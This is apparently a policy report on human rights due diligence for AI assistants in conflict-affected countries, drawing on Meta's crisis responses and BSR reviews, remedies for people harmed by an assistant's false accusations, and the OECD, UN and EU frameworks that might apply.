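Meta uses its Crisis Policy Protocol to guide the temporary measures it takes on its social networks when violence or unrest breaks out. In 2025, trusted partners warned Meta of growing violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where the M23 armed group was seizing territory. Meta designated a crisis, gave its reviewers new guidance, checked the keywords its software searched for and applied its rules for high-risk places. It had monitored the conflict since late 2021 and had already listed some false claims that could lead to violence, so it could act on the warning without first studying the conflict. In its account, Meta does not say how long each step took.

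Speed matters in crisis response. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticises Meta for acting too late during the 2024 riots in Britain. Meta designated the country a high-risk location on 6 August, after users had published all three posts that the Board later ordered it to remove. Meta was slow even in a country with a free press and a language that many Meta employees speak.

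Suppose that a year after release the developer in the invented country has turned on agent features in the capital, and the fighting spreads towards it. The warning signs might be a partner's report of new roadblocks, a sudden rise in questions about shelter or a government order to cut phone networks. The developer can change four parts of the service within hours, because none of the changes requires it to retrain the model:

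| Part of the service | Emergency change | What the change could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on fast-moving events | Give the time and source of every report, and attribute every claim about who carried out an attack | Some answers become less useful to people who must decide quickly |
| Data retention | Delete conversations after an hour, unless the user saves one for a complaint | Raters have less time to find mistakes |
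| Features | Turn off agents and memory | Some people lose help they depend on |
| Staffing | Call in standby raters for both languages, including some abroad | New raters may not know the latest slang or place names |

An on-call manager should be able to order any of these changes for 72 hours based on reports from two independent sources. The senior human rights manager then confirms or reverses the order within a day. The head of the product team can object but cannot block it. A false alarm would leave people in the capital without agents for a few days, whereas waiting for certainty could lead to deaths. Each order needs an end date, because otherwise an emergency limit can stay in place for years without anyone reviewing whether it is still necessary.

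Hasty changes can also do harm. In May 2021 an employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's software then hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. BSR recommended better checks on new blocked terms. The developer could require a northern speaker to approve each term, then run a few dozen saved questions in both languages to see what else it blocks.

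Blocking everything an armed group says may be just as dangerous. After a case about speeches in the Syrian conflict, the Oversight Board asked Meta to consider suspending its ban on sharing information from listed groups when people need it to stay safe. At the end of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. If insurgents in the invented country announce that they will shell a road at noon, the assistant should pass on the warning and say who issued it.

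AI developers have published little about how they would handle such a crisis. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes plans for an election, including tools for identifying AI-generated media. Anthropic's use of Clio during major events can help it notice problems, but does not settle who acts on them. Meta's protocol, as the company describes it, covers posts and accounts, and its framework for advanced AI concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The companies may have private plans for responding to war, but users and local organisations cannot prepare for measures they don't know about.

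### Withdrawing without cutting people off

The developer should withdraw the assistant if keeping it available endangers people and no narrower restriction would protect them. This could happen if a law gave the army access to every conversation, or if soldiers beat anyone they found with the assistant on their phone. A rise in wrong answers about roads would not normally justify withdrawal, because the developer could block those answers and keep the rest.

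A company withdrawing an assistant should remove the most dangerous parts first, starting with agents and stored conversations, then open-ended chat. The nurses' first-aid instructions can stay longest because they are fixed pages that the app can store on the phone and show without a connection or an account. Before open-ended chat ends, the assistant should give users the numbers of clinics, legal advisers and mine-clearance teams, by voice as well as in writing.

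A month's notice before withdrawing the assistant would let people find alternatives, but it could also prompt them to save old chats on phones that soldiers search, so the announcement should warn them of this risk. If soldiers are already punishing users, the developer may have to remove the assistant from the app overnight and tell people through local radio. It is also important to delete records routinely, before anyone demands them, because destroying them after a court or government demand may be a crime and could put local staff in danger.

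### What Meta did about its Israel and Palestine review

A company can monitor well and still not fix the problems it finds. The best-documented case is Meta's response to BSR's review of its conduct in May 2021. That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. The Oversight Board then asked for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Unlike BSR's Myanmar study, the review examined Meta's past conduct directly. It also drew on the company's enforcement data.

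BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some content and left up other content that broke its rules in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the fighting. Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who did not understand the Palestinian dialect. Software trained on those reviewers' decisions would probably repeat their mistakes.

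BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their right to non-discrimination, among other rights, but it found no intentional bias. It could not calculate how unequal the error rates were because nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules. Similarly, a developer that ran a classifier only in the northern language would record many violations in the north and hardly any in the south, mainly because it had looked only in the north.

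BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten, carry out four in part and study six. It declined one, which Lawfare identifies as funding public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as "fully implemented". That total includes four things it was already doing before the review, and its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. A more informative count would be:

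| Position in June 2025 | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already done before the review | 4 | The final update does not identify them |
| Completed later, fully or in part | 12 | Sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect |
| In progress | 1 | Publishing how often governments report posts under Meta's own rules |
| No further action | 4 | Tracking how much hatred targets each group |

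The update does not show how many of the 12 were partial, but at least one probably was. BSR had asked for more staff and resources to answer urgent reports from partners and governments, and Meta had promised to do only part of this. The update describes better tools and clearer rules for these reports but mentions no extra staff.

The item in progress mattered to Palestinians because BSR wanted the figures to include reports from Israel's State Attorney's Office. In its report to the Oversight Board on the second half of 2025, Meta declared the Board's similar recommendation complete, but the regular figures it cited cover the European Union and Türkiye, so they do not show how often Israel asks Meta to remove posts.

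In a joint letter in October 2024, reproduced in Article 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups told Meta that its action was insufficient. According to the shareholder proposal *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, posted on the investor site PRI, the final update lacks tangible evidence of progress. In an earlier reply to other criticism, Meta (2025) said it was still the only company to have published third-party due diligence on Israel and Palestine.

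Meta deserves credit for publishing the findings and three progress reports, which is far more than it did for Ethiopia. But the critics are right about the evidence. The dialect system began operating in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. Meta says it expects fewer errors as a result but gives no error rate from before or after the change, so readers can't tell whether Palestinians benefited.

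### Whether commitments last

Less than two months after the dialect system began work, Meta announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Meta limited automated detection mainly to illegal content and the most serious violations, and began waiting for user reports before acting on lesser ones. It also required its software to be more certain before removing a post. These changes could help Palestinians whose posts Meta had wrongly removed, but they could also leave more hateful posts online in places where people are afraid to report them or do not know how.

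In April 2025 the Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and published nothing about any prior human rights due diligence. It asked Meta to assess the effects, including those of reduced automated detection in countries at war. On its page for one of the cases, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta replied that it had assessed the risks in advance and would consider whether the Board's request was feasible. It was still considering this at the end of 2025.

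Meta's 2024 human rights report, published in December 2025, left out the January changes. The digital rights group SMEX called the report's substance outdated in many ways. In its next report, Meta again said it had assessed the risks, but it did not publish the assessment. It also said it may use automated detection more widely in countries in crisis, as it did against hateful conduct in Libya. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on Meta recognising a crisis in time, which it failed to do in Britain.

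OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's updated recipe for Meta* calls Meta's changes a retreat from the human rights policy it adopted in 2021. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* also criticises the Oversight Board for welcoming parts of the announcement before analysing it. Meta never withdrew the policy, but the policy did not stop Meta from weakening safeguards without a public assessment. Meta also decided not to track how much hatred targets each group, so it has no regular figures on whether Palestinians, Jews or anyone else now face more of it.

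Meta has been more careful about Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. It asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out before expanding the feature beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned in March 2026 of risks in repressive countries, conflicts and some elections. The Board wanted Meta to share its criteria every six months, with evidence of how it applied them to each country. Meta agreed to this only in part in its *Community Notes PAO* (2025, updated June 2026), which promises updates on "any criteria we consider".

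The developer in the invented country could make its promises harder to abandon. It should require the same two signatures to weaken a safeguard as to release the assistant, and give partners 30 days' notice with a written assessment. The developer can put this duty in its contracts with the partners, so that a new chief executive cannot cancel it with an announcement.

### Remedy for someone who never used the assistant

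Suppose the block on naming informers fails, and the assistant tells a militiaman that a certain villager works for the army. The villager's cousin sees the reply. The villager escapes, but the militia burns down his house. The villager has no user account, cannot read and speaks only the northern language.

The villager should be able to complain by phone or in person at a clinic, or have a relative or partner organization complain for him. The person who takes his statement needs to know what the cousin saw, roughly when, and how to reach the villager safely. A complaint form that required a screenshot would exclude him, because the only copy may be on the militiaman's phone. A record of the complaint could also endanger him, so the partner organization could keep his name to itself and send the developer only what it needs to investigate.

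If the villager complains after eight days, the developer will already have deleted the conversation. The developer can still ask the same version of the assistant about him many times, in both languages and with different wording. To do this, it has to keep old versions of the model and its instructions. If the assistant makes the accusation in 2 percent of its answers, 100 attempts have an 87 percent chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.98^100), and 300 attempts have a more than 99 percent chance. A test that finds nothing does not prove the villager wrong, because the militiaman may have phrased his question differently or given false information earlier in the conversation.

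The developer controls the model and chose to delete the record, so it should not make the villager bear all the uncertainty. A plausible account should be enough for the developer to block the accusation and pay for a safe place to stay. Before paying for a house, it can ask for more evidence, such as the cousin's statement and a partner's visit.

Remedy could include:

- **Correction.** The developer gives him a statement, in writing and as a recording, that the assistant had no evidence against him. It contacts people who received the accusation only if he agrees, since a correction could remind them of it or reveal that he complained.
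- **Apology.** The developer admits its own mistake, which Facebook's apology to Sri Lankans largely avoided.
- **Compensation.** It pays for his relocation and its share of his losses. The militia remains responsible for the fire, but he has little chance of collecting anything from it.
- **A change of practice.** Engineers repair the block, repeat the tests and tell him what they changed.

The developer should also look for other victims. In 2021 Meta penalised some users for posts it had wrongly removed. BSR found that the penalties remained for users who had not appealed, so people who did not know how to complain, or were afraid to, got no remedy. If the assistant falsely accused one villager, the developer should test whether it also accuses people with other northern names, without waiting for them to complain.

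### Judging an assistant's complaint tools

The Guiding Principles set eight criteria for a company's own complaint mechanism. ChatGPT offers a practical test. It has a thumbs-down button for rating replies, and in 2023 OpenAI introduced a web form for asking it to keep someone's personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. The original form asked for the prompts that had produced the information and evidence such as screenshots. Applied to the villager's case, the two tools would do poorly on most of the criteria:

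| Criterion | What it requires | How the button and the original form compare |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | OpenAI judges complaints about its own product |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help with any barriers | The villager cannot use the button, and the form requires reading and internet access |
| Predictable | The steps and time limits are clear | A thumbs-down does not open a case with a deadline |
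| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | He would have to find out what the militiaman typed |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can judge results | A thumbs-down brings no news of what happened next |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | The form could stop a false statement, but its purpose is not to compensate anyone |
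| A source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Ratings can help improve the model, but only from people who use it |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults the people it serves about the design and discusses complaints with them | Neither tool gives him a conversation with anyone |

OpenAI designed these tools to collect feedback and handle privacy requests, and they suit those purposes. A developer in a fragile state needs a third channel for serious harm, with a phone line in every language the developer offers and a reply within a day when someone's life is in danger. Complainants should be able to appeal to a panel that includes northerners and that the developer cannot dismiss. The villager must be able to accept help without giving up his right to sue, even if the courts in the north are still closed at the time.

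## Laws, standards and outside scrutiny

The villager whom the assistant named as an informer needs more than the developer's promise to treat his complaint fairly. Whether a law or standard can help him depends on which companies it applies to, whether it covers harm outside the countries that adopted it, whether it covers releasing a product to users, and who can enforce it. As of December 2026, none of the main international instruments is strong on all four points.

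### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The most detailed standard is the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates it to 19 February 2026 and calls it the only government-backed framework that covers the entire AI value chain. All the OECD's members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it, according to Abelson and Bijelic's *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and applies to suppliers of data, computing power and money; companies that build or deploy AI; and businesses that use it. Both the developer and the app's owner in the invented country should therefore follow it.

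The guidance has six steps. The middle four closely match those of the Guiding Principles, and the OECD adds one at each end:

1. **Embed.** The company puts responsible conduct into its policies, gives senior managers oversight and plans for failures.
2. **Identify and assess.** It looks broadly for risks, then studies the most significant ones in depth.
3. **Stop, prevent and reduce harm.** It can release a system gradually, restrict features or suspend the system.
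4. **Track.** It checks how the system performs in conditions like those in which people use it.
5. **Communicate.** It publishes the risks it found, how it ranked them and what it did.
6. **Remedy.** It tries to restore people to the situation they would have been in without the harm.

The OECD says little about conflict. It lists conflict zones among the facts a company should consider when it first looks for risks, and tells companies to review their findings when they start operating in a new country. Where local law contradicts international standards, the OECD advises companies to negotiate before deployment, and to consider staying out or withdrawing if they cannot respect human rights there. Its guidance contains no method for analysing a conflict, so a developer would still need the UNDP guide to learn that its choice of language could make a war worse.

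The OECD's rule on priorities is also looser than OHCHR's. Under the OECD's rule, a risk's significance depends on both its severity and its likelihood. A company facing one rare but severe risk and one common but mild risk should monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant. The developer could follow this rule and still fix the grain prices before the mined road.

The complaints system is the most useful part for the villager. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run offices called National Contact Points, which promote the guidelines and handle complaints. Anyone can bring a complaint about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the office in a country where the company is based or operates. A partner organisation could complain on the villager's behalf in the developer's home country while the courts in the north are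 closed. The office can offer mediation and must issue a final statement. It cannot order the developer to pay for his house, and mediation won't work if the developer refuses to take part.

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, calls the guidance useful but criticises it for not listing the many harms AI can do. Trade unions made a similar complaint about its "risk-agnostic" approach. The OECD says it avoided focusing on particular risks to keep the guidance from going out of date. That concern is reasonable for technical dangers, but less so for long-standing ones such as soldiers searching phones or neighbours denouncing each other. A product team new to human rights might not think of either without a list.

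### What the UN has added

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers states and businesses that buy or deploy AI without developing it. The owner of the messaging app is one such business, although the report concentrates on AI built for specific tasks rather than general-purpose assistants. The Working Group's experts said when presenting the report that businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities" (ReliefWeb, *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*).

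The Working Group reports that Spain's football league was fined for allegedly failing to assess the effects on data protection before it introduced biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. An app's owner could say the same about an assistant that another company trained.

A separate OHCHR report covers companies that design and develop AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. OHCHR's 2026 report addresses governments. Its main recommendations, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, are that states should require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI in real use, publish the assessments, and prohibit uses whose risks cannot be adequately reduced.

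This is good advice for a government that wants to protect people, but in Myanmar, an official with the power to inspect an assistant could use that power to find dissidents. It would be safer for the developer's home government to order the audit, but that government would need to accept responsibility for harm abroad. The UN reports can only encourage it to do so.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding treaty on AI. It covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, but the Working Group points out that each state decides how far to apply the treaty's measures to other companies. The treaty also has exemptions for national security and defence.

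The Council's assessment method, HUDERIA, is more useful to a developer because anyone can follow it voluntarily. An assessor studies the context in which people will use a system, consults those it may affect, rates the possible harms and writes a plan to reduce and remedy them, then repeats the work as circumstances change. Developers could use HUDERIA to structure a country study, but it doesn't give outsiders the power to demand one.

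### The EU's due diligence directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) would turn parts of the Guiding Principles into law for very large companies. Since its amendment in February 2026, it applies mainly to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 1.5 billion euros, and to foreign companies with a turnover above 1.5 billion euros inside the EU. It covers a company only if the company meets these thresholds two years in a row. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the amendment cut the directive's scope by 70 percent, leaving 2,907 companies by a count from the Dutch research organisation SOMO.

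The threshold for foreign companies depends only on their sales in the EU. A foreign developer with 100 million users in Africa and Asia would be exempt if it earned only 1 billion euros in the EU. The app's owner in the invented country would also be exempt because it earns nothing in the EU.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive applies equally to harm in Ethiopia and harm in France if the company is within its scope. According to the European Commission, national authorities will enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Victims will have a right to full compensation if a company is liable under national law. But member states do not have to apply the rules until 26 July 2029.

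It is less clear whether the directive covers the release of an assistant. Companies must examine their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities". Among business partners that bring a product to customers, the chain includes only those that distribute, transport or store it for the company. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said the original 2024 text excluded what such partners do in connection with a company's services. An assistant inside another company's app looks more like a service than a physical product.

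BSR reads the directive more broadly, arguing that how a company designs an AI system to deal with bias or privacy is part of its own operations, so the resulting harm is in scope. BSR sells advice on complying with the directive and wrote this before the final amendment, but its argument still fits the amended text, which covers a company's own operations.

If BSR is right, the directive would work best where a developer offers its assistant directly to people in Ethiopia, with no partner in between. It would work less well in the invented country, where the developer might have to answer for a model that falsely names people as informers, but not for an app owner that keeps sensitive chats for years. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the EU had been asked to avoid this gap by covering the use of technology products, including use by others.

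The chain of activities also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export. This could exempt some sales of surveillance technology to armies.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in its text.

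The Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They have to set out who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. An Ethiopian seeking asylum in Germany might benefit from this duty if an official used such a system on the application, but not when asking an assistant about a road in Amhara.

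The EU has delayed even this limited duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the rights assessment. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* adds that the Omnibus gives organisations more leeway in carrying out the assessments.

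Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document new models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

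These duties come closest to covering the assistants that people use in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but the Act requires developers to address systemic risks at the EU level. If a model endangered people only when they wrote in Tigrinya, that risk would probably not qualify. Ethiopians may still benefit when a developer fixes a fault for Europeans, because developers often offer the same model everywhere.

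The Act can also leave people abroad with less protection than Europeans. The Working Group criticises it for allowing companies to export systems that the EU bans at home. The Act also doesn't cover AI made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

| Instrument | Harm to people in Ethiopia | Release of an assistant there | Who can enforce it | What an Ethiopian user can use now |
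|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance | Counts | Covered | National Contact Points, without power to give orders | A complaint in a country where the company is based |
| EU due diligence directive | Counts | Probably covered if the developer offers it directly; doubtful through a local app | National authorities and courts | Nothing before July 2029 |
| AI Act: rights assessment | Counts only if an organisation under the Act uses AI on them | Not covered | National authorities | Nothing |
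| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Does not count by itself | Not covered separately from release in the EU | European Commission | Indirect benefits from a safer model |

People in Myanmar are in much the same position, and their country's cybersecurity law exposes them to the military instead of protecting them. For now, a court case like the one against Meta in Kenya may be a victim's best chance of a binding order, if they can find a court with jurisdiction.

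### What companies have published

Because there is so little binding law, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Meta has published more about human rights than most companies, but its country assessments are about social media posts, so they do not show how its AI assistant might affect people in the same places.

In 2019, Google published only the executive summary of an early human rights impact assessment of an AI product. BSR had carried out the assessment of the product, a tool that recognises celebrities' faces in films and videos. Google planned to offer it to a small group of media companies, which it could vet individually. A developer releasing an assistant to everyone with a phone cannot vet its users this way.

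The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can contain evidence that a human rights impact assessment needs, such as rates of harmful replies, but they do not replace one. A tester can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests without learning that a country's army searches phones or that people in its north resent the national language. If the companies have studied Myanmar or Ethiopia without publishing the results, people there cannot check them.

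In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, published a more direct example, a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of AI and machine learning that Coppi includes as a case study. Taraaz, a research organisation, assessed the foundation's own AI tools for volunteer editors, the ways outsiders could use generative AI to harm Wikimedia's projects, and the use of Wikipedia's content to train other companies' models.

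The third subject makes the study a useful model for AI developers because the foundation looked beyond the tools it controlled. A developer could similarly examine what messaging apps, armies and aid agencies do with its model. But the study identified possible harms without measuring whether they occurred, and it covered a group of online projects rather than people in one country, so it does not show how to assess an assistant in a war.

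Other companies are further behind. The Working Group found in its consultations that many businesses had only begun to identify how the AI they buy affects human rights. Based on 70 interviews across the aid, technology and public sectors, Coppi reports that technology companies keep shrinking their human rights teams and replacing their earlier commitments with sales pitches to the defence sector. The interviews are good evidence of what people who deal with these companies have noticed, but they don't measure how many jobs each company has cut.

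### Who pays and who grants access

Facebook paid for both 2018 assessments, and an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings. Payment alone does not explain the results, because Article One was more critical than BSR. Facebook's control over scope and publication had clearer effects. BSR did not judge the company's past conduct in Myanmar, and Sri Lankans waited 20 months for a short summary.

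Assessors would see very little without a company's consent, which is a good reply to critics who want them to refuse company money. An outsider can ask an assistant 3,000 questions in Tigrinya, but only the developer can show how often its classifier misses a threat, what users complained about or who approved the release. BSR could compare Meta's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew because Meta gave it internal data. A company that expects a hostile report may withhold its data.

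This justifies working with the company, but not letting it choose every question or withhold the report. The developer in the invented country could promise in the contract to publish the whole report except details that would endanger someone. It should sign before anyone knows the findings, because afterwards it will have a reason to prefer a summary.

The law can also require companies to pay for audits without letting them refuse the auditors access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI that employers use in hiring and promotion decisions. The Working Group reports an urgent need for independent bodies to audit AI more widely.

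Auditors would also need to be independent in practice. The due diligence directive defines an independent verifier as an expert who is "completely independent from the company", has no conflicts of interest and is accountable for the quality of the work. A strict reading could exclude a consultancy that hopes to sell the company more advice.

A pooled fund would make assessors less financially dependent on the companies they assess, and it would not require a new law. Six developers could pay equal shares, about 17 percent each, and let outsiders choose the assessors. The fund could pay for one conflict study of Ethiopia for all six to use, so local groups would not have to answer the same questions six times. Each developer's assistant would still need its own tests.

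| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Access to internal data | Main weakness in a fragile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment the company commissions | The company | As much as the company allows | The company can narrow the questions or publish only a summary |
| Mandatory audit | The company or a regulator, depending on the law | The law can require it | The regulator may not count harm abroad, or may itself be dangerous |
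| Pooled fund | Independent managers | Only with each company's consent | A company can leave the fund after a critical report |
| Buyer's condition | The buyer, or both sides together | Whatever the contract provides | Small buyers cannot insist |

A mandatory audit is the only one of these options that can force an unwilling developer to open its records. It would help people in Ethiopia only if the law required auditors to examine effects there and the auditors included people who knew the languages. Until such a law exists, the best substitute would be a pooled fund with access terms that each developer has signed in advance.

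### Conditions in aid agencies' contracts

Aid agencies buy technology for people in many of the places where assistants are most dangerous. Before buying an assistant, they could require evidence that it is safe in the languages those people speak. Some governments already set similar conditions. According to the Working Group, Chile asks AI suppliers, in its standard purchasing terms, for measures of fairness, analyses of bias and extra data protection.

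Coppi found that aid agencies' purchasing rules are badly suited to AI. The rules are meant for comparing the prices of products that are expected to stay the same, but AI features often arrive later, through updates to software an agency already uses. Like any deployer, an agency needs a contract that requires notice of such changes, and it should be able to keep a new feature off until someone has tested it.

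An agency could also ask for test results in each language, a ban on training models with refugees' conversations, and the right to send in an outside assessor. A large buyer may get some of these, but a small local charity using a free version has almost no leverage because the supplier loses no revenue if the charity leaves.

It would help if aid organisations bought AI assistants together. The UN's computing centre already offers UN agencies shared hosting and a protected environment for testing AI, so several agencies could use the results of one thorough test there. Donors could pay for local charities to use those results too, or make safety evidence a condition of the grants that fund the software.

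Coppi thinks aid organisations can best reduce the risks by developing their own systems, using open-source software and suppliers they trust, but recognises that most cannot afford this while aid budgets are falling. The OECD suggests a cheaper approach, in which companies concentrate their checks on "control points", the few suppliers on which many others depend, such as the developers of large models. An aid agency could then question one developer instead of assessing ten apps built on that developer's model, though it would still have to test the app it chose.

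These conditions protect only people who use the agency's version. A refugee who leaves the clinic and asks the same question in an ordinary messaging app gets whatever safeguards the developer and the app's owner chose.
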